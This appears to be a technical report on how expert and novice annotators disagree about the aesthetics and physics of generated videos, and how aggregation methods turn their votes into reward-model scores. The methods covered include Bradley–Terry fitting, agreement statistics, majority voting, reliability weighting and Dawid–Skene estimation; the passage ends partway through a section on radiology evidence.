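# Disagreement between expert and novice annotators on aesthetics and physics, and whether reward models should account for expertise

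## How several people's judgements become one reward score

Annotators are people who label, rate or compare items so that developers can train or test an AI system. When the system generates images, video or text, the items are mostly its own outputs, and annotators judge how good an output is or which of two is better. Developers then fit a reward model to these judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score, which developers use in place of a human judgement when they train a generator or pick the best of its outputs.

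Some of the disagreement between annotators reflects differences in their training. A film editor notices things in a shot that a casual viewer misses, and an engineer may notice that an object falls incorrectly when most people don't. Researchers disagree about whether a reward model should treat all annotators alike, trust some more than others, or keep their judgements separate.

In a hypothetical case, ten annotators compare two clips that a video generator made from the same prompt, a cup falling off a shelf. Clip A is beautiful, with warm light and careful framing, but its cup falls at a constant speed instead of accelerating, an error that is easy to miss. Clip B looks flat and dull, but its cup falls correctly. The seven annotators who are novices in mechanics all prefer A, while the three who studied mechanics at university all prefer B. A reward model must still give each clip a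 single score.

### From labels to scores

Annotators mostly record either ratings or preference pairs. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 459 annotators, who scored generated videos from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible) on physical laws that applied to each scene. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) showed annotators two videos side by side and had them choose one, with no ties allowed. *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two formats. Its nine annotators first marked each video as reject, borderline or accept on a shared list of criteria, then ranked up to six videos by their own taste, and a ranking can be split into pairs. Developers often favour pairs because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, people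 tend to find comparing outputs easier than assigning numbers, and do it more reliably.

Several annotators usually judge the same item, so developers need an aggregation rule to combine their labels into one. For ratings, the common rule is to take the mean, which can hide how much the annotators disagree. If seven annotators rate the fall in clip A at 4 and three rate it at 2, the mean is 3.4. If six of the same annotators rate clip B at 3 and four rate it at 4, the mean is also 3.4, even though they disagree far less about clip B.

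When annotators compare two clips, developers can label the pair by majority vote. For the cup clips, this gives the label "A is better" and discards the three votes for B. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another option, which is to keep the proportion of votes for A, 0.7, as a soft label. Inbasekar and colleagues pooled all 2,696 votes with equal weight. Tam and colleagues used whichever outcome (win, loss or tie) the most annotators chose, and dropped the 1,119 of 8,181 pairs that had no single most common outcome.

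The standard way to get from pairs to scores is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the logistic function, converts any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to minimising the average, over all votes, of this loss:

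L = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives clip A a score of 1.0 and clip B a score of 0.5. The difference of 0.5 implies a 62% chance that an annotator prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47, for each vote for A and 0.97 for each vote for B, so it averages 0.624 over the ten votes, seven for A and three for B. Widening the gap lowers the average loss until the gap reaches ln(7/3), about 0.85, where the model predicts 70% for A and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611. If the developers had kept only the majority label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only other training pairs or a deliberate penalty on large scores would limit the gap. The aggregation rule therefore affects how strongly the reward model favours A, even when A wins under every rule.

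In practice, a neural network computes r from the prompt and the output, and training adjusts the network over many thousands of pairs. Its scores for new clips reflect whatever patterns distinguished winners from losers in those pairs. If most pairs resemble the cup clips, the network will learn to add points for warm light and good framing and to subtract little for an odd fall. The scores have no natural zero, because adding ten points to every clip's score doesn't change the differences between scores, which determine the probabilities.

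*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula, and two of them matter when annotators differ. The first is that preferences are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A panel can break this rule even when each member obeys it. Tam and colleagues found that 7% of their sets of competing videos contained a cycle of majority preferences, which no assignment of single scores can reproduce. The second assumption is that there are no annotator effects. The score r has a subscript for the clip but none for the person, so the fitted value depends on who was on the panel. If the panel had three novices and seven experts instead of seven novices and three experts, each voting as before, the gap between the clips would change from +0.85 to −0.85. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled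 comparisons yield a score that depends on how the developers sampled the annotators, modelled the labels and chose the loss, rather than a neutral human preference.

### What agreement statistics leave out

Researchers who collect labels usually report how much their annotators agree. The simplest measure, percentage agreement, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two annotators. Ten people form 45 pairs. On the cup clips, 21 pairs of novices and 3 pairs of experts agree, so agreement is 24 out of 45, or 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected if all ten had chosen by tossing a coin.

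Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for it:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement to expect if both annotators handed out labels at random, each in his or her usual proportions. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, given all the labels pooled together. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It also suits ratings, because the researcher can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

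Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Of their twenty labels taken together, fourteen fall in one category, so chance alone would make them agree on about 56% of the items, and alpha comes to only 0.095. Cohen's kappa for the same data is 0.091. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls the two statistics equivalent for two annotators with complete data, which holds only approximately.)

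Both statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. A negative alpha means that annotators disagree more often than they would by chance, which Krippendorff attributes to systematic disagreement or sampling error. If two annotators judge ten pairs of clips, each choose the left-hand clip five times, and never choose the same clip, alpha is −0.9. Either opposed standards or one annotator mixing up the buttons could produce that result. A value slightly below zero on a handful of items may be due to chance. In a larger panel, alpha cannot fall far below zero because annotators on the same side agree with each other. Ten annotators who split five against five on every pair reach only about −0.11.

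None of these figures separates random disagreement from structured disagreement, which one can predict from who the annotator is or what kind of item they are judging. Suppose the panel judges 100 pairs like the cup clips, with the prettier clip on the left in half of them, and every pair splits seven to three. The three dissenters might be random each time, or they might always be the three people who studied mechanics. Percentage agreement is 53% in both cases. Alpha is about 0.07 in both, because its calculation uses only how many annotators gave each label to each item. Cohen's kappa, averaged over the 45 pairs of annotators, is also about 0.07 in both. If the dissenters are always the same, though, 24 of the individual kappas are +1 and 21 are −1, so a researcher who printed the whole table would see the two camps.

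Random and systematic errors in labels affect a trained model differently. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the coders' errors were random, the network largely ignored them and did better on the true labels than on the corrupted ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing against the corrupted labels overstated its real performance. For relationships of moderate strength between features and labels, this happened at kappa values between 0.67 and 0.8, which the field then regarded as tolerable. Their network was a classifier, but a reward model fits patterns in votes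 in much the same way, so it can also learn a habit that seven out of ten annotators share.

### Three hypotheses about a split vote

What the seven-to-three vote is evidence of depends on how it came about. The simplest hypothesis is that one clip really is better and that all annotators perceive this with equal noise:

P_k(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

P_k is the probability that annotator k prefers A, and β is a positive number that sets how closely choices follow the scores. Neither r nor β varies with k, so this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with rescaled scores, and chance determines who dissents. If three of ten people dissent at random, the chance that they are exactly the three with training in mechanics is 1 in 120. One such match suggests that the annotators are not equally noisy, provided somebody defined the groups beforehand, and a run of matches would rule out equal noise.

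Equal noise also implies that annotators who judge the same pair twice should repeat their choice about as often as they agree with each other. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) point out in *Consistency is Key* that researchers rarely report this self-agreement. Inbasekar and colleagues reported it for one annotator, who judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them. Average agreement between different annotators was 66.9%, with an alpha of 0.273. The gap fits poorly with equal noise, but the evidence is weak because the annotator was a co-author, may have remembered some of the videos, and may have been more consistent than the other six.

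Another possibility is that one clip really is better but annotators are unequally reliable:

P_k(A over B) = σ(β_k(r_A − r_B))

An annotator with β_k near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a large β_k almost always picks the clip with the higher score. Xu and Jurgens (2026) write the general form of this hypothesis as p(y_ij | z_i, a_j) in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement. Under this hypothesis, the label y_ij that annotator j gives to item i depends on the item's single hidden true label z_i and on the annotator's own parameters a_j.

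If clip B is better, unequal reliability would explain the split by treating the three experts as reliable and the seven novices as guessing. But the chance that seven people guessing at random would all choose A is only 1 in 128. The novices' agreement looks more like the result of a shared misconception, a wrong belief that leads many annotators to make the same error. In this case, they may believe that things fall at a steady speed. The formula can represent this only if β_k can be negative, but that would imply that novices tend to prefer the worse clip in every pair, which doesn't follow from their misjudging how things fall.

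Finally, the annotators may be applying different standards:

P_k(A over B) = σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

Each annotator now has a separate reward function r_k. Xu and Jurgens describe the corresponding models as fitting a separate predictor for each annotator. Suppose clip A deserves 3 for beauty and 1 for physics, and clip B deserves 1 for beauty and 3 for physics. A novice who gives beauty a weight of 0.7 and physics 0.3 scores the clips 2.4 and 1.6, and prefers A with a probability of 69%. An expert with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 scores them 1.4 and 2.6, and prefers A with a probability of 23%, so the two can disagree without either making an error.

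When novices prefer clip A, in which the cup falls incorrectly, their votes don't show whether they noticed the error and accepted it or missed it. Asking them which cup falls correctly can show this. If they answer B, they noticed the error but apply a different standard when choosing the better clip; if they answer A or guess, they missed it. The professional annotators in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) partly addressed this problem by judging visual quality, motion quality and how well a video matched its text separately. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place labelling tasks on a scale from surface facts that anyone can observe to judgements that draw on personal background and belief, and expect a single true label only at the factual end. The question of how the cup falls belongs near that end, unlike the question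 of which clip is better.

Evidence that seems to show annotators have different standards can often be explained another way. In Tam and colleagues' data, two annotators chose the same video 83–85% of the time when either of them had rejected one of the two, but only 57–62% when neither video had a flaw. They interpret this as people sharing a sense of what is unacceptable and differing in taste beyond it. That may well be right, but equal noise would produce a similar drop, because votes between two good videos with nearly equal scores will be nearly random.

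The formulas are also nested. The formula for different standards reduces to the one for unequal reliability when every r_k is a multiple of one common r, and that formula reduces to the one for equal noise when every β_k is the same. A model with a separate r_k for each annotator will therefore always fit the training votes at least as well as the simpler models. Researchers can tell whether the separate r_k capture real differences between annotators only by testing the model on votes held out from training.

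### What makes an annotator an expert

An expert is an annotator with training or professional practice in the thing being judged, and a novice is one without. The same person can be an expert in one domain and a novice in another. The three people who studied mechanics are experts on how a cup falls but may be novices on lighting, while a photographer among the other seven would be the reverse. Published labels do not always reflect this. Inbasekar and colleagues call four of their annotators domain experts and the other three external, but one of the external annotators has a background in visual art and may be the most expert of the seven on composition.

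Studies identify experts by their credentials, their experience or their measured accuracy, and the choice can change who counts as an expert. Credentials such as a degree or a job title are easy to check but are only indirect evidence of skill at a particular task. Experience is time spent or cases seen, and it can include practice at annotation itself. Someone who has compared thousands of generated videos may be quick to spot a melting hand without any training in anatomy or physics. Measured accuracy is the share of correct answers on gold items, whose right answers the researchers know independently. An attentive novice may score better on these items than a physics graduate in a hurry.

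Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer. Researchers can build gold items for falls because they can film a real cup falling or calculate its path. They have no such check for beauty, so "accuracy" there means agreement with a reference group whose authority is part of the dispute. Agreement among experts does not settle the matter either, since James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying biases they share. This report defines expertise by training and practice, so whether experts judge better remains an open question in each domain, and the answer can differ between a clip's beauty and its physics.

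### Four views on the ten votes

Some people would pool all the labels and count the ten votes equally, expecting individual noise to cancel out as the number of annotators and items grows. Others would estimate how reliable each annotator is, often from the labels alone, and give the more reliable ones more weight. A third group would rely on experts and let the three annotators who studied mechanics decide any question about the fall. Finally, some researchers would keep the annotators' judgements separate, an approach called perspectivism, because they regard a stable difference in standards as information that a single label loses.

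## The case for pooling all labels

People who pool labels treat most disagreement as random error. They take the three votes for clip B as a sign only that the comparison was hard, and they would respond by collecting more votes. Pooling is also the cheapest of the four approaches, because developers don't need to record who voted or test anyone's skill.

### Why independent errors cancel

The mathematical argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied it to votes by juries and assemblies in 1785. Suppose five annotators answer a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each annotator is right 70% of the time, and one annotator's errors tell you nothing about another's. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

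P(exactly 3 right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

P(exactly 4 right) = 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

P(all 5 right) = 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five novices each choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such novices, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, about as often as a single expert with 90% accuracy. If nine novices cost less than one expert, pooling the novices' labels is the better purchase.

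The annotators need not be equally good. If two annotators are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 87.7% of the time. That is a little worse than either of the better annotators alone, but developers often don't know who they are.

Pooling improves accuracy only if annotators are right more often than wrong. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more such people makes it worse. Their errors must also be at least partly independent. If five people who are each right 70% of the time all make the same errors on the same items, their majority is also right 70% of the time. If they share one judgement on half the items and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 76.8% of the time, and no number of extra annotators can raise that above 85%.

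The cup clips show that the result of pooling depends heavily on whether annotators' errors are independent. Suppose one of the two clips is better, each is equally likely beforehand to be that clip, and each of the ten annotators is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a vote of seven to three makes the odds about 30 to 1 that A is better. If the seven novices all reason from the same misconception, their votes count as one, and the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of B.

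Averaged ratings follow the same logic. If each annotator's rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ, the mean of n ratings has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each rating's error has a standard deviation of σ = 1 point and the errors are independent, averaging five ratings cuts the typical error from 1 point to 0.45. If annotators' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, averaging five ratings cuts it only to 0.66, and even an unlimited number of annotators would cut it only to 0.55.

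A reward model averages votes further, because it learns from many similar pairs at once. Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer A to B, but carelessness reverses one vote in five at random. A then receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the votes. The fitted gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Developers can therefore collect one vote on each of many pairs instead of many votes on each pair, and the network can learn the common pattern. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, in which random errors had little effect on what a network learned, supports this.

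### Earlier comparisons with experts and with more complex methods

The best-known early evidence for pooling comes from language tasks. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) hired non-experts through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The five tasks included rating how similar two words are and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Cheap and Fast* reports high agreement between the non-experts' labels and existing expert labels on all five. But these tasks suit non-experts unusually well, because even people with no training in linguistics have spent a lifetime reading. Few people have similar practice at judging physics, such as checking whether a falling cup accelerates correctly.

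Researchers then asked whether any method beats a simple majority vote. The main alternatives weight votes by each annotator's estimated reliability. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 aggregation methods and released code for them. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) used that code to run majority voting and nine other methods on 19 datasets with known answers. Workers had judged, for example, the sentiment of tweets, the breed of a dog or whether a photograph contained a duck.

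Majority voting picked the right label for 82.0% of items, averaged over the datasets. The Dawid–Skene model, devised to combine doctors' diagnoses, reached 83.1%, and the best of the nine models compared with majority voting reached 83.5%. Seven of the nine had higher averages than majority voting, although Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that most such models do worse. The gains are small and uneven across datasets, and only one of the nine beat majority voting at the 5% significance level. That model took over three hours on the largest dataset, where majority voting took 3.5 seconds. A new method proposed by Li and colleagues also reached 83.5%, with stronger statistical support and a running time closer to majority voting's.

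A gain of 1.5 points removes about one error in twelve, which may or may not justify the added complexity. Li and colleagues think majority voting does well because most real datasets have at least five labels per item and mostly competent workers. They expect more complex methods to help more when there are three or fewer labels per item or many careless workers. All of their items had an accepted right answer, so the results are weak evidence about judgments of beauty.

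Another advantage of pooling is that it doesn't rely on a detailed theory of how annotators err. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) illustrates this with annotators who are experts on only one type of item. The Dawid–Skene method gives them most of the weight on every item and so mislabels the other type, while majority voting remains accurate. In another of the paper's examples, a few experts work among many spammers. Dawid–Skene does better there because it identifies the experts, whom the spammers outvote under majority voting.

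### What PhyGround's 459 annotators agreed on

PhyGround, a benchmark for which Lin and colleagues collected ratings of physical plausibility, is the strongest recent evidence for pooling judgements of physics. Eight video generators each made one clip for each of 250 prompts, giving 2,000 clips. Of the 459 annotators, 35 were graduate students who had taken university physics courses, whom Lin and colleagues call the expert group. The others were students or graduates recruited through selective North American universities, so they were not representative of the public. Each annotator rated about 13 clips, scoring each one on three general qualities, such as whether objects kept their shape, and on two to four physical laws.

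Lin and colleagues removed 107 annotators, or 23.3%, before pooling the labels from the other 352. Most of those removed had given nearly the same score throughout, or the same score to every question about a clip. Disagreement with other annotators led to removal only when the person also showed signs of carelessness, such as never playing the videos. A rule based on disagreement alone could have removed a physicist for noticing what others missed. All 2,000 clips had at least two annotators before the removals, and 1,831 still did afterwards. Each clip's final score was the plain mean of its ratings.

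To test whether these means were stable, the researchers split the 352 annotators into random halves 100 times and ranked the eight generators separately from each half. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.93 for the general qualities, 0.91 for the physical laws and 0.93 overall. With eight generators, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking gives a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used each clip's median rating instead of its mean.

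They also measured how far the generators' scores on the general qualities moved when the pool of annotators changed:

| Change to the pool | Typical shift in a generator's score (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Drop 30% of annotators at random | 0.033 |
| Keep 100 annotators | 0.079 |
| Keep 50 annotators | 0.123 |
| Keep 20 annotators | 0.204 |
| Keep 10 annotators | 0.294 |
| Undo the quality control (459 instead of 352) | 0.059 |

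A shift of 0.204 is about as large as the widest gap between neighbours in the overall ranking, so a panel of 20 could easily reorder the generators. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of a large pool. Twenty annotators rating 13 clips each supply only about 260 sets of ratings, and the scores would be steadier if the same people rated more clips. In the last row, removing 23% of annotators for poor work moved the scores almost twice as far as removing 30% at random. This suggests that the careless annotators pulled the averages in a consistent direction, and so that disagreement is not only noise.

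Lin and colleagues argue that a mixed pool suits their benchmark because annotators judge visible outcomes in everyday scenes rather than calculate forces. Most adults can see when a ball hangs in the air or a shadow points the wrong way. To ensure this, the researchers kept only prompts whose outcome a viewer could check without expertise or frame-by-frame analysis.

The argument is convincing for gross errors but weaker for subtle ones. Under the note on gravity, annotators were to expect unsupported objects to fall, thrown objects to follow curved paths and poured liquids to descend. The cup in clip A does fall, so an annotator could follow the note and still give the clip the top score. Experiments on intuitive physics, people's untrained sense of how things move, can better show whether novices notice subtle errors.

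Lin and colleagues don't report separate scores for experts and non-experts, so their data don't show whether the two groups agreed. The stable rankings don't show this either, because a random split puts about the same small share of experts in each half. Any difference between the groups therefore affects both halves equally and leaves the correlation high. The 35 experts were also too few to influence most scores. With an average workload, they would have rated at most 441 of the 2,000 clips, leaving nearly four in five without an expert rating. The direct test would be to rank the generators separately from each group's ratings, then compare the two groups' scores on the same clips.

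### From ranking generators to labelling clips

A reward model has to tell apart two clips from the same prompt, often made by the same generator, so it would need more than agreement between both groups on how the eight generators rank. After quality control, PhyGround had about 570 sets of ratings per generator but only 2.3 per clip. If a single rating is typically off by one point and the errors are independent, the average for a generator is off by about 0.04 points and the average for a clip by about 0.66. The generator ranking can therefore be reliable even when most labels for individual clips are imprecise.

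Errors that most annotators share are also harder to see in a ranking. Suppose most annotators overlook objects falling at constant speed, and all eight generators produce such falls equally often. Every generator's average score rises by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but each affected clip's score is too high. A reward model trained on those scores would learn not to penalize such falls.

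PhyGround's agreement figures are closer to what a reward model needs, because they compare clips made from the same prompt. Lin and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences, left out ties, and found that annotators' preferences agreed 76.0% of the time on the general qualities, 74.5% on physics and 73.0% on the total. On an optimistic reading, the physics figure supports pooling. If two annotators err independently and are each right 85% of the time, they agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and a majority of three such annotators would be right 94% of the time. But annotators who are each right only 15% of the time would agree just as often, so agreement shows that people respond to something in common without showing that they are right.

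The researchers also trained an automatic judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the averaged ratings for seven generators and tested it on the eighth. Its mean scores differed from the human means by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. This suggests that a model can learn a pattern in pooled ratings and apply it to a new generator. But the measure only compares means for each quality or law, so a judge that gave every clip the average human score would have a difference of 0% without distinguishing between clips. The comparison also uses the pooled ratings as the correct answers, so it can't reveal errors that the annotators share.

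### Asking a clearer question

Developers can also reduce disagreement before aggregating labels by giving annotators better instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for reward models that judge answers to questions about images. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked answers down over details the image left unclear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions and explained what counted as major.

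The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 0.61 in the pilots to 0.75 in the final round. For judgements of which of two answers was better, non-disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. If errors are independent and all annotators are equally accurate, the first change implies that individual accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%, and the accuracy of a majority of three from about 94% to 98%. Differences between the rounds other than the rewritten instructions may have contributed. Still, rewriting instructions probably costs less than building a statistical model of every annotator, so it makes sense to try it first.

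All of these annotators were experts hired at $250 an hour, so their early disagreement can't have come from mixing experts and novices, and the improvement doesn't show that novices would benefit equally. Some of the gain also came from telling annotators to set certain objections aside, which isn't the same as making them more accurate. For the cup clips, clear instructions would have to specify whether falling at constant speed is a major error. That might help the ten annotators agree, but the developers would have decided how much physics matters before anyone voted.

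## The case for weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Even with clear instructions, some annotators are better than others at seeing what they were told to look for. People who favour weighting accept much of the argument for pooling. They assume that a question has a right answer and that several votes together get closer to it than most single votes do, but they object to counting every vote equally. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu et al., 2010) describes a panel with one true expert, where the novices all give the same wrong label, so a majority vote produces that label. Developers who knew each annotator's accuracy could often correct for this, so most of the research concerns how to estimate it.

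### What known reliabilities are worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely beforehand. An annotator answers correctly with probability p, whichever answer is true. A vote for A then has probability p if A is correct and 1 − p if B is correct, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). If annotators err independently, each further vote multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each annotator's vote counts for a fixed weight:

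w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The total weight behind A minus the total weight behind B is the logarithm of the odds that A is correct. The answer with more weight is therefore the more probable one, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average than choosing it. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a novice who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One such expert outweighs five such novices (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43). An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

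With one expert and four novices, a majority vote is right 78.6% of the time and a weighted vote 90%. The novices' combined weight of 1.62 is less than the expert's, so the weighted vote always follows the expert, and developers could have asked the expert alone. Weighting is more useful in a panel of two experts and three novices with the same accuracies. A majority vote is then slightly less accurate than one expert, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The novices' votes matter only when the experts disagree, in which case they break the tie. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses a five-person panel with this pattern of weights and acknowledges that it may seem counterintuitive that giving the less competent voters some weight is better than ignoring them.

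Weighting can also reverse the result of a vote. If all ten annotators are equally accurate, the seven-to-three vote on the cup clips strongly favours clip A. But if the three experts, who chose clip B, are right 90% of the time about which cup falls correctly and the seven novices 60%, the odds are about 43 to 1 for clip B, assuming independent errors.

For ratings, the corresponding rule weights each annotator by 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of that person's error. Raykar and colleagues show that this gives the most precise unbiased average. Suppose an expert's ratings are typically off by half a point and four novices' ratings by a full point. The expert then counts as much as the four novices together, and the weighted mean is typically off by 0.35 points, compared with 0.41 for the plain mean and 0.50 for the expert alone.

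Nobody knows p exactly. Developers can estimate it by testing annotators on gold items, but short tests give unreliable estimates. On ten gold items, about one in six novices with 60% accuracy will get eight or more right, and about one in four experts with 90% accuracy will get eight or fewer. The formula also gives infinite weight to any annotator with a perfect score. For very short tests, Berend and Kontorovich consider the cruder weight p − ½, which stays finite but can't make full use of a single outstanding expert. They also analyse a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about each annotator's accuracy. If developers begin by crediting everyone with one imaginary right answer and one wrong one, an annotator who gets five out of five has an estimated accuracy of 6/7 and a weight of 1.79.

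### Estimating reliability without known answers

Gold items cost money, and answering them takes time away from the items that developers want labelled. But the ordinary labels also contain information about accuracy, because accurate annotators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. If two annotators err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

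*Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses this formula for a judge who estimates other people's competence by how often their votes match the judge's own. A judge who is right 60% of the time agrees with a 90% expert on 58% of questions and with another 60% novice on 52%. As estimates of competence, both figures are too low, but they rank the two people correctly.

With three annotators, one can solve for the accuracies themselves. Write c for twice the agreement minus one. The formula then simplifies to c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and three such equations give

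(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

In a panel of one expert and two novices, the expert agrees with each novice 58% of the time and the novices agree with each other 52% of the time, which gives c values of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the expert's accuracy is either 90% or 10%. Developers can't tell which from the labels alone, because three annotators who were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates. They have to assume that most annotators beat chance, or check the labels on a few items with known answers.

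The calculation also needs a lot of data. On 100 shared clips, the novices' agreement rate of 52% could easily come out at 47% or 57%, which would change the answer completely. It assumes that annotators' errors are independent too, so if the two novices agree more often because they share a misconception, the formula will overrate them and underrate the expert.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the method that most later work builds on. They wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true entries. Their model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. Suppose annotators mark the fall in each clip as plausible or faulty:

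| True answer | Novice marks plausible | Novice marks faulty | Expert marks plausible | Expert marks faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Faulty | 70% | 30% | 15% | 85% |

If half the clips are faulty, this novice is right 62.5% of the time, and weighting by overall accuracy would give each of the novice's labels a weight of 0.51. The table shows that the two labels deserve different weights. The novice is six times as likely to mark a fall faulty when it is faulty as when it is not, so a "faulty" label gets a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, not far below the expert's 2.14. The novice marks most falls plausible whether or not they are faulty, so a "plausible" label gets a weight of only 0.31.

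The method estimates the tables and the true answers together by alternating between two calculations, an approach called expectation–maximisation (EM). It starts from a guess at the answers, for which Raykar and colleagues use the share of votes each answer received.

The maximisation step treats the current answers as if they were correct and measures each annotator against them. A clip that currently has a 77% chance of being faulty counts as 0.77 of a faulty clip and 0.23 of a plausible one. The estimated chance that annotator j gives label l when the true answer is k is

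C_j(k, l) = (sum of P_i(k) over the clips that j labelled l) / (sum of P_i(k) over all clips that j labelled)

Here P_i(k) is the current probability that k is the true answer for clip i. The average of P_i(k) over all clips gives π_k, the estimated share of clips whose true answer is k.

The expectation step then holds the tables fixed and recalculates the probability of each answer from the labels:

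P_i(k) ∝ π_k × the product of C_j(k, l_ij) over everyone who labelled clip i

where l_ij is the label that j gave. Suppose half the clips are faulty, three novices mark a clip plausible and one expert marks it faulty. With the table above, the odds that it is faulty are 0.85/0.10 × (0.70/0.95)³, or 3.4 to 1. That is where the 77% comes from, although a majority vote would have called the clip plausible. The new probabilities go back into the maximisation step, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing.

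A simplified example shows how the method finds an expert whom the majority often outvotes. The panel has one expert with 90% accuracy and four novices with 60%. The example gives each person a single accuracy instead of a full table, and assumes there are enough clips that chance plays no part. The method starts with the majority labels as its answers.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of the expert | Estimated accuracy of each novice |
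|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 70% |
| 2 | 78% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | 62% |
| True value | 90% | 60% |

At first, the majority labels make the novices look more accurate than they are, because the novices helped to make those labels. After three rounds, the expert's weight is just large enough that only all four novices together can overrule the expert. From then on, the answers are right 89.0% of the time instead of 78.6%. The estimated accuracies take several dozen more rounds to come within a percentage point of the true values. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones and still not the best overall. Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

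The starting point matters most when there are few annotators. Two annotators have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to estimate each one's accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as annotators and set the initial tables from 400 human-labelled items.

### Independence and the evidence from radiology

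Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each annotator behaves the same way on every item with the same true answer, and that annotators' errors are independent given that answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification of reality that has still proved very useful. Raykar and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is generally false. Almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so radiologists agree on such cases more than the model predicts. Clips also vary in difficulty, because some faults are glaring and others last only a few frames.

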